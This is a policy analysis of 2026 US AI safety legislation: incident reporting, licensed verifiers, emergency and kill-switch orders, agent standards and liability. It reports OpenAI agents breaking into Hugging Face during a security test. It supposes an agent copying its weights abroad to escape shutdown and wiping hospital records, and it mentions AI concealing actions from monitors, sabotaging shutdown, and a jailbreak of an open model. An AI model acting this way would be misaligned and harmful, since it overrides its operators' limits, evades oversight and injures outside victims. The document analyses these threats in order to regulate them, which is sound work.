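Developers in every tier would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

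Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The developer would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which the state laws might not have covered. The bill excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but has no such exception for loss of control. It also doesn't define "loss of control", so companies might disagree about whether they need to report an agent that ignores one instruction and then stops when told. The Under Secretary could require additional information in the reports, and it would help to define the term at the same time.

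Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. Breaking the reporting, framework or audit rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue to collect the penalties, even where their states could no longer make the rules.

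Employees are often the first to know that a company is hiding something. The bill would let anyone, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But it has no equivalent channel for reporting that a company has ignored its framework, and it does not include the draft's protection against retaliation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which slightly overstates the gap.

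### How the licensed verifiers would work

Independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate. They would review models that a company used internally as well as those it released. Romney's bill and S. 2938 provide for government scrutiny, but mainly of models that a developer wants to release.

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this is more flexible than writing technical standards into law, because an IVO could adopt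 a better test without waiting for Congress.

The approach still needs agreed testing methods, which the Institute for Security and Technology found lacking. Without them, a cautious Under Secretary might decide that no applicant could truthfully promise an adequate assessment. The verification requirement would then never take effect, because very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the office licensed the first available one. The Under Secretary could also license IVOs that use weak methods, and the public might mistake their results for proof of safety.

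Once hired, an IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress them. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and its own account. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

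Six months is a long time for companies that release several models a year. The bill partly deals with this by requiring an IVO to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident. Neither provision would make a company wait for an assessment before releasing a model.

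The IVO could recommend changes but could not itself force the company to make them. The bill sets penalties for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to address "circumstances mandating corrective action". That might cover companies that reject the advice, but the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs and may refer only to their own failings. If so, a company could publish a report stating that its safeguards were inadequate and keep selling the model. Many customers and investors would object, but a company confident of its lead might do it anyway.

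### Who would check the verifiers

A developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, much as public companies do with their financial auditors. An IVO with a reputation for strictness might therefore lose customers to a more lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by setting rules on conflicts of interest and requiring the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on the IVO market.

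The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make the fix. This rule would encourage IVOs to look hard for flaws, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect their licenses.

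The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over harm from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Because the exception doesn't cover property damage, someone who lost only property could not sue, even if the IVO had lied on purpose.

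Immunity has a practical purpose, since a small verification company could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few would enter the business if one mistake might ruin them. But the bill could have capped damages, or protected only honest mistakes, instead of excluding nearly every claim. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, wants a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, the main penalty verifiers would face for bad outcomes is losing their licenses. The immunity does not cover developers, whom victims could still sue under existing law.

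### When a catastrophic risk is acceptable

IVOs would judge whether a model's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. They would not have to find that the model was safe. The June draft already used the term, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows. This standard resembles the approach to drug approval that Gary Marcus recommended to senators in 2023.

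The standard counts a model's benefits, so it can allow one that speeds up medical research even if it slightly increases some other danger. A rule that instead required proof of no catastrophic risk would ban every powerful general-purpose model, because no developer could provide that proof.

However, the bill gives no common unit for the comparison and does not specify whose estimate of the benefits an IVO should use. Developers have an incentive to predict large benefits. The comparison is also lopsided because it weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic risks. An IVO would count the money businesses saved by automating work, but not the fraud that the same model made easier, unless that fraud was large enough and came from a single incident.

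A larger problem is that the test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose a developer could halve the chance that its model helps someone make a biological weapon by adding a filter that costs almost nothing. If the model's benefits already outweigh the risk without the filter, the existing mitigation is acceptable, and the IVO has no grounds under the definition to insist on the filter. Under a better standard, the IVO would also assess whether each additional precaution was worth its cost.

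The bill also sets no maximum risk, so the more useful a model seems, the more danger it may pose and still pass. The people who benefit may differ from those who bear the risk, since a catastrophe could kill people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. For extinction, the conclusion depends on how the IVO estimates a very small probability and how much weight it gives the loss of all future human life. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the bill would let the developer choose between them.

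### An emergency order from start to finish

The Secretary of Commerce has the power to stop a model. Suppose an IVO decides that a company's model could help a novice produce a deadly virus and that users can easily get around its safeguards. If the IVO considers the catastrophic risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need that official's agreement, and can also act without a referral.

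Normally the Secretary would warn the company and give it a chance to respond or fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately and explain the reason in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, in this example on March 10. It could suspend the model entirely or restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could, for instance, cut off the biology features without disrupting millions of other customers. The order could also stop development or internal use.

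The company would have ten days, until March 20, to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, which would be due by April 19. The Secretary would have to show the company the evidence and prove that it was adequate. But the Secretary, who issued the order, would also choose the hearing officer and make the final decision on whether the order was justified.

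A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days, which here means until April 24. It ends sooner if the Secretary decides the hearing early and does not issue a final order within a week. A final order requires a written finding, based on the facts, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary issued one on April 20, it would expire 90 days later, on July 19. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

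The company would have to wait for the final order, 41 days in this example, before it could challenge the evidence in court. It could bring a constitutional claim earlier. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear the case on an expedited schedule, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, but does not decide the scientific question afresh. The company could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

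Violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the reporting rules. Anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by copying the model's abilities into a new one. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, but others who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

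The company could ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it once the danger had passed or the company had met the order's conditions. Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days, and the public would see a redacted version of each final order.

### How imminent the danger must be

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition means a Secretary could issue an emergency order whenever such a chance exists, even if the disaster itself might be years away. A court might reject that reading because it deprives the word "imminent" of most of its meaning.

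The literal reading would let a Secretary stop a company from training a model that might later escape control, without waiting for visible danger, by which time it could be too late. It would also let a hostile Secretary suspend nearly any frontier model, including one that an IVO had approved, because the finding does not require the Secretary to consider benefits. The narrow reading would protect companies from that abuse but leave a model with inadequate safeguards on the market until the danger became acute. Congress could avoid the problem by stating how likely and how near the harm must be.

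The bill would make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other attempt. If the law had been in force when the Trump administration blocked two Anthropic models in 2026, blocking them because of such a risk would have required a named decision-maker, a written explanation and a hearing. Trahan has called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). The limit would apply only to actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration might still restrict a model for another reason, such as export control.

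### What states would give up

The bar on "new substantive obligations" in transparency, audits and incident reporting is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still apply general laws to developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own governments' use of it.

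The clause is broader than the narrow exchange its sponsors describe. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above the compute threshold. A developer could train a dangerous biology model below that threshold, have no duties under the federal law, and still be exempt from a state audit requirement. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more developers would be exempt from both.

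The word "new" is also ambiguous. The sponsors clearly mean to displace laws that states have already passed, but a state could argue that obligations that predate the federal act are not new. A company would reply that the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Congress could settle this by naming the statutes in the bill's text instead of in a summary.

The bill sets no later date for preemption, so states would lose their powers as soon as it became law. Developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, and verification would start later still. California could lose rules already in force before anything replaced them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants the sponsors to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready. That would add little work for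 developers, since they must already comply with the state laws.

### Support, reservations and a rewrite

The narrower preemption won over some critics of the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June, now called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he added that it still had flaws. Trahan's office collected this praise, so it doesn't show how common such enthusiasm was, and several of the supporters it quoted asked for changes. ARI also considered the bill an improvement but still opposed its preemption of state safeguards.

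Industry's response was more guarded. TechNet, a trade group, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing discussion but did not endorse its details. Trahan's office did not quote CCIA, whose economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the value of displacing three laws that apply to a few frontier developers.

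House Democrats remained divided. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo of California, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told an audience in September, "We need to get Jay's legislation done." Lieu continued to oppose any federal law that would prevent states from setting stricter rules. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

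Before that could happen, Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also expand incident reporting and add new duties for recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

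His hesitation is understandable because the sponsors had promised developers a uniform national standard in July, and the new version would no longer provide one. If Illinois kept a stricter audit rule, a company would have to satisfy both Illinois and the federal government. The revision might attract Democrats who rejected the earlier preemption clause, but it gives Republicans and the industry less reason to accept the new duties. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". That is simple when one law allows 72 hours for a report and another allows 15 days, but difficult when a state requires weaker audits but broader disclosure than federal law.

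Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor. In June, Axios had predicted that if Democrats won the House, their framework would probably replace the bipartisan one as the main basis for federal AI rules. Congress had recorded no action on the original H.R. 9925 since its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

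## Bills written after AI agents broke into Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to make AI companies keep a working off switch. By early October, other members had proposed technical standards for agents and two ways to make developers pay for the damage agents do.

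### The break-in

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. An autonomous agent system had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials its services used. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets but was still checking whether the intruder had affected customers' data.

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI said its models were responsible. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes a security test gone wrong, involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

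OpenAI's agents had other targets too, and the company has since notified "dozens of third parties" about their activities, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", which made it hard to apply hacking laws written with human criminals in mind.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

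Drafting of Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), began before the public knew about the break-in, though the bill looks like a response to it. The text is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, the day the attack ended. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21.

An earlier dispute may have prompted the bill. Roll Call (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors cite both that dispute and the Hugging Face break-in, and object that officials had to "awkwardly use an export law".

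The bill covers only companies that meet its dollar thresholds for computing and revenue and offer their AI systems to outsiders, so a company that kept its only powerful model to itself would have no duties. OpenAI would be covered because of its public products, and its duties would then probably extend to its unreleased models, because the bill defines the technology it covers only by the cost of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could apparently lower the thresholds, which officials could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

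Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one dangerous ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not expressly require companies to practice using the switch. If a technical defect caused a violation, the company would avoid any penalty by fixing the defect within 30 days of discovery.

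The Secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage;
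- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This definition of loss of control is narrower than the one in S. 2938, which could include an assistant that pursued the intended goal but made a mistake, such as booking a meeting at the wrong hour.

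The Secretary of Homeland Security could sometimes act before any damage occurs, because concealment can come first. But a dangerous ability alone would not justify an order. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a deadly virus, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk. This limit weakens the sponsors' claim that their bill addresses the Anthropic case, because their own announcement describes the problem in that case as what the models could do.

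The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such definition. Companies need to provoke bad behavior to study it, but Congress could protect that work and still cover a model that attacks someone outside the test.

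A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours of an order, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The petition would not pause the order, which would have no expiration date, unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and the bill includes no prison terms.

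Lieu urged Congress in August to pass the bill before the end of the year. Crowell & Moring expected him to push for it in the next Congress as well.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler (R-New York) announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in early September to help organizations find and control the agents in their own networks. Under the bill, NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built each one, watching for behavior outside its limits and cutting off its access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

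NIST would have a year to finish the standards. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would be voluntary for most organizations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

A good inventory makes an intruding agent easier to notice because the agent will not be on it. Verified identities would help less. Hugging Face could have traced the attack sooner if the agents had carried reliable identification, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control may not present any.

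Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, support the bill. They know the technical problem well and could also gain customers if more organizations adopted the standards. Most organizations could ignore the standards, which would keep the burden on them light but also limit the protection. Nothing in the sponsors' summary would make an AI developer run its own tests more safely.

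### Suing the developer

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a victim to sue over losses of at least $5,000. But the law firm Dickinson Wright points out that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking in. A victim could still sue for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care.

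Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Both could face lawsuits and criminal charges, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies should "develop responsibly or face prison time".

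OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would have trouble denying that it knew they might be able to hack, because it was running a security test with a model focused on hacking. A case under the new rule would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a biological virus without breaking into a computer.

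On October 7 Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That matters because the victims of a runaway agent may have no connection with the company that built it. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but those terms would not bind a hospital that never signed them.

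Hawley and Murphy would make developers pay only if they were at fault. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability, under which a frontier developer would pay for all catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the victim could not prove a defect. Courts would not have to decide how careful the developer should have been. But the developer would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of its model's benefits to society, so it might withhold a model worth releasing. A fault rule avoids that problem but leaves victims uncompensated when the developer took reasonable care.

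Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a middle course in which courts would keep negligence as the basis for liability but borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product cases, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help a victim who could prove what an agent did but not which training decision caused it.

### One emergency, three tools

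Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company that stores records for 200 hospitals. It gets in at 9 a.m., and its developer notices at noon. At 6 p.m. the agent copies its model's weights to rented computers abroad. The next morning the copy erases the records, and patients die because doctors cannot see their allergies or prescriptions.

Technical standards could help first. If the records company kept a current inventory, it might spot the unknown agent soon after 9 a.m. and cut off its access. This would work only if the company had adopted the standards and was watching closely.

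At noon the agent still depends on the developer's computers, so the developer could stop it by using the kill switch to stop the model. After 6 p.m. the switch would leave the copy running.

In a fast emergency, a government order would probably come too late. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. The bill would help mainly because the developer would already have a switch and could use it without waiting for an order. An order would be more useful against a slower danger or a developer that refused to act.

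A lawsuit could compensate the hospitals and the patients' families, but it could not undo the deaths. Liability could have helped prevent the break-in only if fear of a judgment had made the developer more careful. The Hawley–Murphy bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to block attempted hacking, but a judge would be unlikely to hear such a case between noon and six. Shutdown and standards, by contrast, can work during an emergency, before the harm becomes irreversible.

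### Copies, mistakes and empty bank accounts

No switch could shut down some of the models already in use. 葉 (2026) notes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report on the September 30 Senate hearing, that a British security company got Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An order to Moonshot would not stop Americans from running copies they had already downloaded. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have nevertheless urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency.

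Lieu replied that "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorized hacking (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A partial remedy is still worth having because the recent attacks came from models that a company could have switched off. For open models, liability could influence whether developers publish the weights at all. The Future of Life Institute proposes holding developers responsible for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after they release a model's weights. That would be hard to enforce against a foreign company with no assets in the United States.

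A shutdown can also do harm. Mistakenly switching off an AI model that a hospital uses to monitor patients could be as dangerous as an attack. The Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But a company would have to obey a mistaken order while it petitioned against it, and the bill provides no compensation for customers. Requiring a tested backup for essential services, rather than only considering one, would reduce this danger without weakening the power to stop a rogue system.

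Severe penalties might also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and executives facing prison might have kept quiet. Mandatory incident reporting would help, but the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might exempt incidents like this one.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that courts and states may not know enough, or be consistent enough, to set clear rules while safety practices are still changing. The NIST standards could help, because a judge could use them as evidence of which safeguards are reasonable.

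The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect on a company that cannot pay the damages. Suppose a startup worth $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying for $1 million. But the startup can lose only the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss is $50,000. If it considers only its own money, it will not buy the precaution. The Kill Switch Act would not solve this problem, because it exempts companies below the revenue threshold.

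Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would charge more for a dangerous model and might insist on the precaution. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) considers no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without anyone having to prove who was to blame. The Future of Life Institute proposes letting victims collect the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model. Hawley and Murphy's criminal penalties would matter even to the head of a company with little money, who could still go to prison.

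## The Senate talks on a legal duty to prevent catastrophe

In a negligence suit, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care only after someone has been hurt. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed giving developers of the most advanced models a federal duty of reasonable care that the Commerce Department could enforce before a disaster. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that a bill might appear the following week. The talks had not produced one by early December.

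### The bill they started from

Thune and Klobuchar had already worked together on AI, introducing S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on November 15, 2023. One sponsor promised "risk-based guardrails, transparency requirements and corporate accountability", according to Vote Smart's *Klobuchar, Thune, Commerce Committee Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023).

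S. 3312 sorted AI systems by their intended use. A "high-impact" system was meant to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A company deploying such a system would have had to report to the Commerce Department on its design and safety plans. A stricter "critical-impact" category included systems that run critical infrastructure, and companies would have self-certified that systems in this category met testing standards.

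Under the bill, a bank's loan-scoring program would have been high-impact, but a general-purpose model that could help someone design a virus would not, because it wasn't built to decide who gets a loan or a job. The infrastructure category came closer to covering catastrophic risk, since an AI system running a dam could flood a town, but it also depended on the system's intended use. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2024. The 2026 proposal shifted the focus from unfair or unsafe decisions to mass death, but Senate aides said it built on the earlier bill, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

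### Warnings, a "hoax" and an accord

The talks became public during two weeks of intense debate about AI. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, WLRN reports. AI stocks fell around the world when markets opened the following Monday.

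Trump replied that day, calling the danger a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies might request regulation because one that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and it would lose less if a rule slowed them all. House Speaker Mike Johnson ignored that problem when he said companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

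Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He was partly right, since the FTC can investigate them. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. But the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which does not set a safety standard for frontier models.

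The companies took some steps voluntarily. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to slow down and suspended training of its strongest models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On September 29 Trump signed the voluntary accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, AP reports. At the White House that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

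In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027.

### What the negotiators discussed

The senators had not published any text when the terms leaked. Most of what is known comes from two Reuters reports, one published by CNA as *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* and the other by Business Standard. Nearly everyone who described the terms to Reuters did so anonymously and warned that the details could change.

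| Term under discussion | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Developers must design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | Senate aides, unnamed |
| The Commerce Secretary may demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist, unnamed |
| The government may block the release of a model it considers unsafe, and the company may challenge the decision in federal court | A Senate aide and others familiar with the talks, unnamed |
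| States may not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | Two Senate aides, unnamed |
| Developers must work with government experts to verify and test models | Klobuchar, in a statement |
| The bill addresses catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats" | Cruz, on X |

The two public statements describe the risks differently. Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include loss of control, while Cruz named only biological and nuclear threats. A duty limited to those threats would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, the event that did most to bring the subject before Congress that summer.

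The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model. If the Secretary could block one without a court order, it would stay off the market while the company sued. Under a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating, the government would have to persuade a judge first, and the company could keep selling the model in the meantime.

### How a duty differs from a license or a fixed rule

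A fixed rule requires a developer to do something specific, whereas a license makes it wait for an official's permission. Senator Mark Warner (D-Virginia) proposed a fixed rule in July in a Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including its weights. The NSA could then suggest security improvements, which the company would not have to make. A company that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, unless it withdrew the model and handed over access within seven days of a warning.

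Compliance with a rule like this is easy to check, because the NSA either had access for 21 days or did not. But a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm but does not specify what they are. It can therefore cover dangers that Congress did not anticipate, and the required precautions can change as the technology does. It also need not delay a release. But nobody knows exactly what the law requires until an official or a judge decides.

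The danger has to be foreseeable, so a company might argue that nobody could have foreseen a kind of catastrophe that had never happened. The September warnings would weaken that defense, because a chief executive who has publicly asked the whole industry to slow down for safety reasons would have trouble arguing in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

### What counts as reasonable

Courts have long experience judging whether conduct is "reasonable". They can compare a surgeon's conduct with what other competent surgeons do, and a builder's with the building code. They have no comparable standard for frontier developers, because experts have not agreed on how to test for several of the worst dangers. Business Standard reports that Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable under the Senate proposal.

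One traditional approach compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a company releases a model that is very good at virology. The model has a filter that refuses dangerous questions, but the company doesn't check who its customers are. Checking the identity of everyone who asks advanced virology questions would cost $40 million a year. An engineered epidemic, the disaster the company fears, would cost $500 billion.

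If the Commerce Secretary demanded proof of reasonable precautions, a company might describe its filter. If government auditors then found that a patient novice could get around the filter, the question would be whether the company should also have checked identities.

One expert estimates that the checks would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $500 billion divided by 10,000, or $50 million, so the company should have paid the $40 million for the checks. A second expert thinks that most would-be attackers would borrow someone else's account, and estimates a reduction of 1 in 100,000. The expected saving is then $5 million, and the checks are not worth their cost. The legal answer depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure, and neither expert can point to past epidemics caused by AI as evidence.

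The judge might look at what other companies do. If most of them check identities, that is good evidence against this one. But even if none does, the whole industry may be careless. A federal appeals court faced that situation in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Radio receivers would have warned the tugs in time, but tug owners had no general practice of supplying them. The court held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. That precedent would give the government only limited help, because everyone knew that a radio could receive a weather forecast, and it is much less certain that identity checks would stop a determined terrorist.

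Even with a license, an official would have to answer the question, but before the release instead of after. By contrast, Warner's July bill would only have required the company to give the NSA access on time, so the company's failure to check identities would not have mattered.

The vagueness could let a hostile Secretary keep demanding more proof, or a friendly one accept whatever the company was already doing. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other advocacy groups also asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. A duty of care could meet that demand if the Commerce Department published the precautions it expected and updated them regularly. Companies would then know what precautions to take, and judges could compare companies' conduct with them.

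### The administration's alternative

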